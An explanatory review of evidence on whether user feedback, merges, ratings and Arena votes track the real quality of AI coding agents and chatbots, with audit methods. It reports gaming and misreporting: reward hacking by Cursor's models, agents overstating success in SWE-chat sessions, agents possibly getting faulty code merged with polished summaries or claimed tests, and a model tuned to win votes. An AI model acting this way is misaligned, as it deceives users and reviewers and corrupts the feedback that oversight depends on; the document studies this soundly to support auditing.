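Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes it easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and will object, so each hack becomes something like a bug report. The researchers add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better.

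The last point is true by definition, but whether the reward captures what users want is in doubt. The rest of the argument has some force. Developers are demanding judges of what they can see. In SWE-chat's sessions with Claude Code, they interrupted the agent, corrected it or reported a failure on half of all turns. They also work on a far greater variety of problems than any company could simulate.

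Neither of Cursor's examples, however, clearly shows a user catching the model. Staff found the falling edit rate through monitoring, which also works in simulations. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments or use only the terminal during simulated training. Staff noticed and added rewards to discourage such habits. Cursor also reports unexpected reward hacking by a later model, Composer 2.5, on artificial tasks such as restoring a feature that another agent had deleted. Live users have the distinctive benefit that they may object to faults nobody thought to monitor.

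Developers can only object to faults they notice. Making faults half as noticeable reduces the penalties as much as halving the number of faults, so training on their reactions alone does not favor better code over code whose faults are harder to notice.

SWE-chat provides a partial test. Baumann and colleagues call a session vibe coding when the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 55.9% when they and the agent both contributed. The researchers also ran an automated security scanner on the project before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for jointly written code and 0.12 for code that people wrote alone. Developers therefore kept a larger share of the agent's code in vibe coding than in joint work, even though vibe-coded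 commits introduced potential vulnerabilities at about three times the rate.

Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher retention may mean that the code was closer to what people wanted, or that they checked it less. The security gap may also reflect the kind of project, since developers chose how to work and may have preferred vibe coding for projects where the scanner finds most to flag. The comparison shows that developers can keep more of the code in the sessions where it has more faults, which should not happen often if they reliably caught the faults. It does not show that agents had learned to hide vulnerabilities. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment in which people with AI assistants wrote less secure code and felt more confident that it was secure.

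Outright misreporting seems to be much rarer. According to Baumann and colleagues, a separate analysis by the research organisation Transluce found agents overstating their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. A developer who believed such a report would have no reason to complain, so training on that developer's reaction would reward the overstatement.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. A complete result is easier to test, but it also contains more code that the user has never read, and many developers already read less. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, based on Cursor's usage data, that the share of developers who let agents commit code without a manual check rose from about 10% to around 40%. Some may review the code later, before it joins the main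 project. Those who don't will still complain when a program crashes, but they are unlikely to object to a security hole, so an agent trained on their reactions gets little reward for avoiding one.

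## Churn, reverts and defects in merged AI code

An agent's code usually goes through another check before it joins the main version of a project. The agent or its user opens a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge or reject. An auditor can treat the merge as a rating, then use the project's history to see whether developers soon rewrote the code (churn), undid the whole change (a revert) or had to fix a bug in it. Open-source projects publish their pull requests and history, so outsiders can run the audit without a company's help.

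### What a merge records

Maintainers often merge an agent's work without showing how closely they checked it. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read the comments, test results and commits of 717 pull requests from five coding agents. In 79.1% of the 364 merged ones, no reviewer had visibly asked for a change or made one. Some may have read every line and found nothing wrong, while others may have barely looked. Reviewers visibly intervened in 29 of 49 merged pull requests from GitHub Copilot but only 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex.

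Rejections are also hard to interpret. Peralta and colleagues found a clear fault in the agent's work in only 35.7% of the 353 rejected pull requests. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating someone else's change, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, found no clear reason for about half of 306 rejected bug fixes. Inactivity accounted for 17.3% and an incorrect fix for 5.6%. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classified 600 rejections and found that the most common pattern was that no reviewer engaged with the pull request.

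Whether a change gets merged also depends on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make software faster. A project's past merge rate and track record improved predictions of merging more than any group of features of the change, and reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of cases. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports merge rates for bug fixes of 81.6% for Codex and 42.9% for Devin, another coding agent. Some of that gap may come from differences in the projects people use each agent on.

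### Following lines of code over time

The debate about what happens to AI code after it is merged began with a report by GitClear (2024), a company that sells analytics to software teams. GitClear studied 153 million changed lines written between 2020 and 2023. It defined churn as the share of lines that developers revert or update within two weeks, and projected that churn in 2024 would be double its 2021 level. GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the data to 211 million lines and reported a fourfold rise in duplicated code. Both reports compare years, not AI code with human code, so other changes in how people work could explain the trend. According to DevClass, about two thirds of the lines in the first report came from private companies, so the figures are hard to check.

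Later studies follow individual lines from the merge onwards. This is difficult because line numbers shift as a file is edited. If a developer inserts five lines at the top of a file, the old line 40 becomes line 45, and a program that checks only position 40 will wrongly report a change. Better trackers follow the line itself when it moves within a file or the file is renamed.

Many lines are still unchanged when a study ends, and researchers have watched some of them for longer than others. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for the same problem, handles this by counting each line only while it is under observation. Suppose developers change 10 of 100 new lines in the first month. The study then ends for 30 of the other 90 because they joined the project late. In the second month, developers change 6 of the remaining 60. The estimated share still unchanged after two months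 is

(1 − 10/100) × (1 − 6/60) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

Treating the 30 late lines as unchanged for the full two months would give 84%, and leaving them out would give 77%. Plotting the estimate for every date produces a survival curve.

A hazard ratio compares two such curves. If developers change 1 in 1,000 of the surviving human lines on a given day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 for agent code means that they change 0.8 in 1,000 of the surviving agent lines. If the ratio stays constant, then

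share of agent lines unchanged = (share of human lines unchanged)^(hazard ratio)

If 75% of human lines are unchanged after six months, a ratio of 0.8 implies that 79% of agent lines are unchanged, and a ratio of 1.5 implies 65%. If the confidence interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

### Do developers rewrite agent code sooner?

GitClear's figures suggested that AI code might be merged quickly and replaced soon after. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested this on 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects, comparing agent and human code within the same project and giving every pull request equal weight. Agent lines lasted longer than human lines, with a hazard ratio of 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93). The ratio was 0.76 for four agents that work under a developer's supervision (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude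 Code). For Devin, which its maker offers as an autonomous software engineer, the ratio was 0.95, not a detectable difference from human code. With every line weighted equally instead, neither difference was significant.

The purpose of a later change is a better indicator of code quality than the fact that the code changed. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed the code added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026 and sorted later commits by purpose. The hazard ratio for agent code relative to human code was 1.11 (interval 0.85 to 1.45) for changes of any kind and 1.49 (interval 1.05 to 2.12) for corrective changes, which are mostly bug fixes. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Because bug fixes are a small part of all changes, agent code can need noticeably more repair without a clear difference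 in the total.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found a similar pattern when it looked for later pull requests that fixed a fault in an earlier one. Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 22.9% had a candidate fix within 30 days, but only 4.5% had one that the researchers verified. Within the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent code as for human code (interval 1.10 to 2.39).

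*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that developers reverted 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of those written by people and 14.5% of Devin's. Most of the agents' pull requests came from projects with no human-written ones in the sample, so the comparison partly reflects differences between projects. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to each pull request's most-changed file. This method misses rewrites that the messages don't mention and may count reverts of other changes to the same file.

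Kraishan also found the lowest churn per changed line in Claude Code's work, but this is probably because its pull requests are larger. The measure divides follow-up commits by the number of changed lines in the pull request. The median pull request had 495 changed lines for Claude Code and 52 for people. At those sizes, three follow-up commits would give about 0.6 commits per 100 lines for Claude Code and 5.8 for people, close to the medians Kraishan reports, 0.5 and 5.3.

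In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked for faults directly by running automated code checkers on files before and after 302,600 AI-written commits in 6,299 projects. They attributed a fault to a commit if it appeared only afterwards and on a line the commit had changed. They found 484,366 such faults. About 89% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Of the faults they could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project.

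That figure is approximate, since the tracking was correct in about 85% of the cases the researchers checked by hand. It also has no human baseline, so it can't be used to judge whether AI code is worse than human code. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

### How measurement can decide the verdict

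In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) investigated how far such findings depend on researchers' own decisions. They returned to the same 215 projects and all 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added, and identified nine choices that researchers have to make in every study of this kind. Researchers must decide how to follow a line, which files to keep, whether to count lines, blocks or whole pull requests, what counts as a modification, how to infer its purpose, and how to identify who made it. They must also decide whether to compare code across projects or only within them, how long to follow it, and how to calculate the uncertainty.

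A specification is one combination of such choices, and a specification curve shows the results of all the combinations side by side. Rahman and colleagues ran 88 specifications, half for the supervised agents and half for Devin, and counted the verdicts under three ways of calculating the uncertainty.

| Specifications in which agent code lasted longer / did not differ / changed sooner | Errors clustered by project | Errors clustered by pull request | Lines treated as independent |
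|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents, across projects | 13 / 9 / 0 | 13 / 9 / 0 | 21 / 0 / 1 |
| Supervised agents, within projects | 11 / 10 / 1 | 12 / 9 / 1 | 21 / 0 / 1 |
| Devin, across projects | 1 / 18 / 3 | 0 / 13 / 9 | 5 / 2 / 15 |
| Devin, within projects | 0 / 22 / 0 | 1 / 20 / 1 | 11 / 4 / 7 |

For the supervised agents, the estimated hazard ratio was below 1 in 42 of the 44 specifications, though only 24 were statistically significant with errors clustered by project. To see whether chance could produce so many, the researchers shuffled the labels for agent and human code 500 times and repeated the analysis. Very few shuffles matched the real data (p = 0.008). Copilot accounts for most of the effect, with a hazard ratio of 0.65 within projects. The confidence intervals for the other three agents all include 1.

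Conclusions about whether Devin's code lasts depend heavily on how researchers calculate the uncertainty. If a maintainer reformats a file and changes 1,000 of Devin's lines in one commit, an analysis that treats lines as independent counts that single decision as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence that Devin's code does not last. Clustering by project accounts for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. In one comparison, this raised the standard error from 0.008 to 0.38, about the same as having 2,000 times fewer lines of independent data.

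An analysis that treated lines as independent would conclude in 15 of 22 cross-project specifications that developers change Devin's code sooner than human code. Clustering by project reduces that number to 3, and shuffled labels often produce as many. This does not show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code. Only 31 projects contained both kinds, so the within-project comparison could reliably detect a difference only if developers changed Devin's code at less than a third or more than three times the human rate.

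A single pull request also strongly affected Devin's result. It added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the main analysis, and developers later changed only 4.8% of them. With every line weighted equally, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90, but it rose to 1.42 without that pull request. Weighting each pull request equally gave 1.19, and weighting each block of lines equally gave 1.56. These weightings measure different things, so researchers have to state whether they are describing the typical line or the typical contribution.

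Some ways of measuring churn are mistakes. When Rahman and colleagues checked a sample by hand, a tracker that relied on line numbers was right about 35.9% of the changes it reported, compared with 98.7% for one that followed the line itself. Keeping third-party and machine-generated files in the data raised the share of human lines that changed from 25.0% to 46.5%, mostly because projects had rebuilt one bundled file. Including these files was enough to make agent code look far more durable than human code.

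The researchers also re-ran the designs of five other studies on their own data, and a single choice could change the result of nearly every one. Xia and Miller's finding about corrective changes depended on how the analyst identified bug fixes. The hazard ratio was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models, and neither was statistically significant. One commit, titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow", only restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. Keyword rules classified it as a bug fix, but two of three language models did not.

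This weakens Xia and Miller's result somewhat, but their classifier, which combined rules with a language model, agreed almost perfectly with hand labels on 100 commits (a kappa of 0.94), while the keyword rules in the re-run scored only 0.38. The better labels also gave a ratio close to Xia and Miller's. Together with the verified fixes in *Who Finishes the Job?*, this makes it more likely than not that agent code from this period needed somewhat more repair than human code. Most of the pull requests date from 2025, and current agents are much more capable.

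### Durable code and misled reviewers

A line of code can last because it is correct or because nobody has looked at it. In December 2024, Devin added a web request without a time limit to one project, so the program could wait forever if the server didn't respond. The fault was still in the latest version when Liu and colleagues checked. They counted it as an unresolved security issue, but it would count as a success in a study of code survival.

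Early changes can be just as misleading, because developers also rewrite good code when they add a feature or adopt a new style. Bug fixes are better evidence of faults, but only of those that somebody found. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, Devin used an undefined variable, which crashed the program whenever that code ran. The maintainer took 42 days to fix it, and less obvious faults may take much longer.

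Xia and Miller found a possible link between weak review and later changes. In projects where the share of pull requests merged without review was ten percentage points higher, the hazard ratio for agent code compared with human code was about 6% higher. One possible explanation is that review catches problems in agent code before the merge. But the measure covers changes of every kind, and the six project characteristics they tested together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Projects that skip review may also differ in other ways, such as how quickly they rewrite code in general.

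Even a reliable gap in quality between agent and human code would not show rater exploitation. Maintainers may know that an agent's work is rougher and accept it because it is cheap, in which case their approval is genuine. Developers may also give agents different tasks than they give people. Conversely, an agent whose code has fewer defects than human code could still get some of it merged by misleading reviewers, for example by reporting tests that it never ran. Rahman and colleagues also found signs of AI use in an estimated 5.5% of the pull requests labelled as human, so the comparison group is not purely human.

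### The missing test

To look for exploitation, an auditor would have to check whether the features that help an agent's pull requests get merged also predict later defects. These features might include a confident summary, many comments, or added tests that check very little.

Suppose an agent opens 200 pull requests in one project, 100 with a polished summary and 100 with a plain one. In each group, 80 are sound and 20 are faulty. The reviewers merge all the sound ones. They catch 15 of the 20 faulty ones with plain summaries, but only 5 of the 20 with polished summaries.

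| Summary | Merged | Faulty among merged | Defect rate after merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85 of 100 | 5 | 5.9% |
| Polished | 95 of 100 | 15 | 15.8% |

The polished summary raises both the merge rate and the later defect rate, although the code in the two groups is equally good. An agent trained to get its work merged would learn to write polished summaries.

This comparison has to stay within one project, because a project with careless reviewers will merge more code and also have more defects. The auditor should also compare similar tasks, since maintainers may rush to merge urgent fixes, and these could break more often for reasons unrelated to how the agent presents them.

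Existing studies supply parts of this test. *Merged, Not Measured* found that one feature of a fix, its share of deleted lines, was associated with merging both within the same agent and within the same project. An auditor could check whether fixes whose share of deleted lines was associated with merging also needed fewer repairs. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined quality after the merge and found that faster merging and higher acceptance did not consistently go with better code. But it compared agents with each other, and it attributed most of the differences in the number of faults to how much code each agent had contributed.

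Counting later bug fixes would still miss faults that nobody has found. Liu and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem because automated checkers can examine code on the day the agent submits it. An auditor could also run the checkers on rejected pull requests. If pull requests with polished summaries had no more faults than others across all submissions, but had more among those merged, the summaries would probably be helping faulty code get past reviewers.

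If 4.5% of merged pull requests normally have a verified fix within a month, an auditor would need about 3,500 with the feature and 3,500 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6% with this test. Few projects merge that many from one agent, so the auditor would have to make the comparison within each of many projects and combine the results, as *Who Finishes the Job?* did for 218 projects.

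## Public ratings and votes compared with measured quality

Shops, universities and hospitals collected ratings long before AI companies did, and researchers have often been able to check those ratings against an independent measure of quality. In some of these studies, students or patients were also assigned to teachers or hospitals by chance, so the results are better evidence about causes than most audits of AI feedback can provide. Whether ratings match quality is also a question for public votes on AI answers, but few people have checked those votes against any independent measure.

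### Amazon stars and laboratory tests

*Navigating by the stars* (de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) is the best-known check of star ratings. It compared the average Amazon ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories, such as car seats and smoke alarms, with scores from Consumer Reports, a magazine that tests products. According to The Fiscal Times, the products had 344,157 Amazon ratings, or about 270 each.

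CU Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016) reports that when two products were compared, the one with the higher user rating did better in tests only 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. User ratings also did not predict resale prices, although reliable products tend to hold their value. When two products tested equally well, buyers tended to give more stars to the one with the higher price or the more prestigious brand.

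Errors in the tests could explain some of the disagreement. If stars and tests each put a pair of products in the right order 69% of the time, and their errors were independent, they would agree in

0.69² + 0.31² ≈ 57%

of cases. But careful tests are probably more reliable than that. If they were right 90% of the time, the stars would have to be right only about 59% of the time to produce the same agreement.

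The journal published three replies. Itamar Simonson, in *Imperfect Progress*, called the conclusions overstated and noted that shoppers combine reviews with other information, while only a small minority consult Consumer Reports. In *Star wars*, de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) write that Simonson also questioned whether objective performance matters at all, that Winer and Fader found the results neither insightful nor important, and that Kozinets objected that the results cover only a small part of what consumers experience. De Langhe et al. accepted only Kozinets's criticism. Köcher and Köcher (2018), in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, later replicated the weak correlation.

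Simonson's doubt about objective performance is reasonable for a product's looks or comfort, but not for how well a smoke alarm detects smoke. Buyers can tell whether a bike helmet fits, but most will never learn how well it protects a head. A seller can therefore get higher ratings by improving the features buyers notice, even if it neglects the others.

The Amazon study doesn't show that sellers did this, because ratings can also misrepresent quality when sellers don't interfere. Bondi, Rossi and Stevens (2025), in *Research*, report that experienced buyers tend to choose better products and then judge them more strictly, so a better product can get a lower average rating.

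Differences in taste can also make average ratings less useful. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) ran a preregistered online experiment in which people earned more if they chose products that suited them. Average ratings raised earnings when everyone had the same tastes. When tastes differed, the ratings left average earnings unchanged and shifted money towards whichever type of consumer the early ratings happened to favour.

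### Votes that attract more votes

Early ratings can also change later ones directly. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013) on a news site where readers vote on each other's comments. Over five months, they randomly manipulated initial scores in an experiment covering 101,281 comments (a count reported by MIT News).

An artificial up-vote made later readers 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. An artificial down-vote had no clear lasting effect, because some readers followed it while others corrected it. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the experiment was necessary because an already popular comment may keep collecting votes simply for being good. Random assignment rules that out, so the study supports a causal conclusion about herding.

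Herding should matter less for thumbs data, since people who rate a private conversation usually can't see other people's ratings. It matters a great deal for an auditor who uses public scores, because two equally good comments can end up with very different scores.

### Popular teachers and later courses

The closest precedent for joining a rating to a delayed outcome is Carrell and West's *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), a study of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The registrar randomly assigns students to professors in the compulsory courses, and everyone taking a course follows the same syllabus and sits the same exam. After introductory calculus, students must take further mathematics, science and engineering courses that build on it, regardless of how well their calculus professor taught.

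Carrell and West measured calculus professors' effects on students' results in the calculus course and in later courses. Professors who ranked high on the first measure tended to rank low on the second (rank correlation −0.68). Students' evaluations correlated positively with a professor's effect on immediate results (0.36) and negatively with the effect on later results (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in later courses came sixth in the evaluations.

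These figures come only from calculus professors, and the negative association is uncertain. It appeared in all six evaluation questions that Carrell and West report, but was significant at the 5% level in only three.

Random assignment kept strong students from seeking out popular professors, so the professors caused the differences in later results. It does not establish that whatever pleased the students also harmed them, because nobody assigned teaching styles to professors. Carrell and West offer several explanations. One is that professors saw the exam in advance and the less experienced ones may have taught more narrowly to it, so their students did better at first and worse later. Another is that students who got a disappointing grade in calculus may have worked harder afterwards. Under the first explanation, the popular professors taught less of lasting value, but under the second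 they may have taught just as much.

### Satisfied patients and survival

In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) analyzed satisfaction scores for 51,946 adults from a national American survey. They also had death records for 36,428 of them, whom they followed for 3.9 years on average. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter spent 8.8% more on health care, had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission, and had a 26% higher risk of death (95% interval 5% to 53%).

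One possible explanation is a kind of exploitation, in which doctors keep patients happy by agreeing to unnecessary drugs and tests, some of which do harm. Another is that sicker people depend more on their doctors and appreciate them more. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for many measures of health, and the association grew stronger when they left out patients in poor health with several chronic diseases. But the study was observational, and the researchers acknowledge that people who tend to be satisfied may also seek care differently. According to a critique from UCLA, medical care could have prevented only 21% of the deaths, and more than half of the deaths came over two years after the survey.

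Most of the same team later studied a larger sample with a shorter follow-up. *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019) covered 92,952 people, 907 of whom died within the two-year survey period. Satisfaction was not associated with death after adjustment only for characteristics such as age, income and insurance. After further adjustment for self-rated health, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying. This association held for women but not for men.

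An association that appears only after adjusting for self-rated health could come from the way people answer surveys. If a cheerful person and a stern one both describe their health as good, the cheerful one is probably sicker and also more likely to praise the doctor. The adjustment would then compare satisfied people with dissatisfied people who are healthier. Adding chronic diseases and medical visits to the adjustment did not weaken the association, which is some evidence against this explanation, though a count of eight conditions is a coarse measure of illness.

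Evidence also weighs against the overtreatment explanation. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, another correlational study, compared groups of patients who had received more or less care of little medical value. Those who received more did not give meaningfully better ratings.

*Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* (Doyle, Graves and Gruber, 2019) used a much better design. In many American cities, a rota or availability determines which ambulance company answers an emergency call, and companies differ in where they tend to take patients. Similar patients from the same postcode can therefore reach different hospitals largely by chance. Among older patients with emergencies such as strokes and broken hips, going to a hospital with a patient-experience score ten points higher lowered the risk of dying within a year by 2.8 percentage points (margin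 of error about 2.2 points either way), from an average of 37.2%. An ordinary comparison of the same hospitals, which did not use the ambulance assignments, gave a reduction of only 0.6 points.

In Doyle and colleagues' comparison of hospitals, higher patient approval went with better measured quality. This doesn't show that pleasing patients saves lives, since a well-run hospital may do both. It also doesn't strictly contradict Fenton and colleagues, who compared individual patients. Averaging ratings across a hospital largely cancels out differences in how generously patients rate. Similarly, an AI company might learn something useful by comparing two models' average ratings, even if ratings of single conversations are a poor guide to which answers were good.

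### Highly rated code with security holes

Programmers vote on each other's answers on Stack Overflow, and many copy the code they find there. Researchers from Virginia Tech, the Technical University of Munich and the University of Texas at San Antonio checked whether the votes favour safe code. According to Help Net Security's *Popular coding advice doesn’t necessarily equal secure coding advice*, they collected 953 groups of similar Java security code examples and labelled 785 answers secure and 644 insecure. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones. Even among posts by users whom the site's reputation system marks as trusted, 34% were insecure.

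Views account for part of the gap. Insecure answers averaged 36,508 views and secure ones 18,713, so insecure answers got about 0.38 points per thousand views and secure ones about 0.27. Adjusting for views lowers the ratio of insecure to secure scores from 2.8 to 1.4. This may overcorrect, because a high score can itself attract views.

The study is observational, and one plausible reading is that voters were rewarding code that worked. A programmer who needs to get a connection working quickly will vote for the code that does it. Turning off a security check is often the quickest fix, and it causes no visible problems afterwards. The votes are sincere, but many of those voters would presumably withdraw them if they learned about the vulnerability. Insecure answers can benefit from this even if nobody intended it.

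### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Visitors to Arena, originally called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena, vote between answers from two unnamed models. By September 2025 the site had collected over 3.5 million votes on more than 400 models, according to Contrary Research.

Arena fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, with one strength for each model instead of a score for each response. It reports the strengths on the scale of chess ratings:

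P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−((R_A − R_B)/400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 200 should win 76%. The two models don't need to have met often, because Arena can infer their relative strength from shared opponents.

Giving each model a single rating also hides disagreements between voters. If programmers prefer model A 80% of the time, writers prefer model B 80% of the time, and the two groups cast the same number of votes, the models tie. Both groups would be badly served if they treated the models as equal, much like the consumers with different tastes in the experiment by Bohren and colleagues.

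Voters tend to like long answers with headings, bold text and lists. Arena's style control tries to remove this effect by adding the differences in style to the regression. For length, the term is

w × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

with similar terms for the formatting. The regression estimates w from all the votes together with the models' strengths. If A's answer has 300 words and B's has 100, the fraction is 0.5. With w = 0.8, that adds 0.4 to the log-odds, so A would win about 60% of the time even if the models were equally strong. Style control credits that advantage to length and leaves A's strength unchanged.

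This adjustment works only if extra length is worth the same whichever model writes it. Some long answers win because they contain what the user needed, and the adjustment removes part of the credit they deserve. It also cannot remove the effect of anything that Arena does not count. A confident tone, a compliment or an invented fact still raises the score, as does agreement with a mistaken user, which Arena voters often prefer.

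### Checking votes against correct answers

Surge AI re-examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company sells data labelled by people it recruits and pays, so it has a commercial interest in discrediting free votes. Its page reports the figure under the heading "52% Wrong", but a disagreement is not necessarily an error, particularly when the prompt has no single correct answer.

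Surge's figure is also oddly high. If voters picked one of two answers by tossing a coin, a perfect judge would disagree with about half of their votes. Taken literally, the figure would mean that Arena votes contain no information about quality, which is hard to believe because stronger models have generally ranked above the weaker ones they replaced. Voters can also declare a tie, so some disagreements may not involve a serious mistake.

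Surge's two examples are more persuasive than its percentage because anyone can check them. In one, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In the other, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene and beat an answer that placed it correctly. People who ask such questions want the right answer, so these votes were probably not genuine preferences. But Surge chose the examples, so they can't show how common such votes are.

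### Tuning a model for the vote

A company that wants a high place on the leaderboard can train a model to win votes. Surge describes a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for Arena. When asked the time, the model produced bullet points, bold text and emojis without answering. In April 2025 this version ranked second, while the version Meta released for download later ranked about thirtieth.

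The contrast shows how much tuning can increase the votes a model gets. It doesn't show whether the tuning made the model less factually accurate, since that would require both versions' results on the same factual questions. Voters may also genuinely enjoy a chattier model.

A company can get a similar benefit without deliberate tuning by testing many versions in private and publishing only the one that scores highest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that private testing and other practices favour large companies such as Meta, Google and OpenAI. The Decoder reports that the researchers analysed more than two million comparisons. Several of them worked at Cohere, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta, Google, OpenAI*, and Cohere has its own models on the leaderboard.

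Arena disputed much of this. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It also said that the critics had undercounted open models, putting them at 8.8% of the leaderboard when the official figure was 40.9%. The critics had also claimed that training on Arena data could improve performance by 112%. Arena replied that this figure came from a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model rather than by human voters.

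The critics and Arena disagreed most sharply over how many points a company gains by picking the best of many versions. The critics estimated more than 100 from a simulation. Arena objected that this number depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary, and calculated a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes.

Arena's figure is close to what chance would produce. If a company tests 50 equally good versions and each score has a standard error of about 5 points, the highest score will be about 2.25 standard errors, or 11 points, too high on average. That advantage disappears once new voters have judged the published model. For companies that test more than ten versions in parallel, Arena promised to label the published model's score provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes.

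Some of the versions a company tests are better at winning votes than others. If one flatters more or formats its guesses more attractively, it will keep winning with new voters, so collecting more votes won't lower its rating. Arena argues that any sizeable gain must come from "substantial model improvements", but this assumes that whatever wins votes is an improvement, which is the point in dispute. OpenAI ran the same risk in April 2025, when it compared several candidate versions of GPT-4o and chose the one that did best with users.

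### What a weak correlation means

If quality varies independently of everything else that affects ratings, then

correlation between ratings and quality = √(share of the variation in ratings due to quality)

When quality accounts for 10% of the variation in ratings, the correlation between quality and ratings is 0.32, whether the other 90% comes from careless clicking, herding, price, brand, honest differences in taste or exploitation. Raters may also be judging something the test does not measure, as when a buyer gives a product five stars because it was cheap. So the weak correlation on Amazon is a good reason not to rely on stars as a measure of performance, but poor evidence that sellers mislead buyers.

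Independent noise pulls a correlation towards zero but cannot make it negative, except by chance in a small sample, so a negative correlation is harder to explain away. Some other factor must raise ratings and lower quality, or at least accompany both. Among patients, that factor could easily be an unmeasured difference between people. Random assignment at the Air Force Academy makes such a difference much less likely, so Carrell and West's modest correlation of −0.31 deserves more attention than many larger ones.

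Auditors of AI systems can rarely run randomised experiments, but they can observe what happens as a company optimises for approval. Carelessness and differences in taste should affect ratings both before and after the optimisation. Exploitation should grow, because the company is selecting for whatever wins approval. Suppose that three successive versions of a model win 50%, 56% and 62% of votes against the same opponent, and answer 80%, 80% and 74% of the same factual questions correctly. The first gain in votes could come from a friendlier tone that users would still endorse on reflection. The second is more suspicious, because the model gained votes while answering fewer questions correctly.

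Even then, the auditor has to look at votes on factual questions separately, because the model may have gained all its new votes on poems and jokes, where nobody was misled, and lost some on the facts. Meta's experiment with heart reactions came close to this design, since hearts rose while the helpfulness score fell, but that score came from another reward model rather than a check of the answers. The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick would make a better test. An auditor could give both the same factual prompts, have people vote on the answers without knowing which version wrote them, and count how often a wrong answer from the version tuned for Arena beat a right answer from the other.

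## A/B tests and model version changes as natural experiments

Companies regularly test and replace the models in live products, which lets auditors compare versions. When approval rises with a new version, an auditor has to find out whether the version caused the rise and whether the higher approval was warranted. Random assignment in an A/B test can settle the first question. The second requires a separate measure of quality or of later outcomes for users. A rise in approval is concerning if that measure falls.

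### What random assignment settles

People who choose a new version may differ from those who stay with the old one. An A/B test assigns versions at random, which makes the two groups alike on average, so any difference in their feedback that is too large for chance must come from the version. The test cannot show how much of that difference comes from real help, how much from taste, and how much from users not knowing something.

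Random assignment doesn't remove selection in who gives feedback. A version that ends its answers with "Was this helpful?" may collect more clicks from satisfied users even if it satisfies no more users than the other version.

A metric that counts only some of the assigned users can also reintroduce selection. Nie and colleagues calculate engagement depth only among people who used Meta's AI characters during the test. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in the control group use the product, for 10 minutes each. The treatment group, also 1,000 people, has 100 similar users plus 20 whom the new version attracts and who try it for 2 minutes each. Average use among users falls from 10 minutes to 8.7, although nobody uses the product less. Dividing by all 1,000 people assigned to each group avoids the problem.

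Companies can also overstate how certain a result is. Han and colleagues assigned users at random to versions of Meta AI, but calculated the uncertainty as if each of the million prompts in a group came from a different person. Someone who likes leaving hearts may leave many. A standard error only 10% larger would make one version's 9.7% rise in hearts statistically insignificant. The 28% rise from the more heavily optimised version would stay significant unless the standard error were about three times as large.

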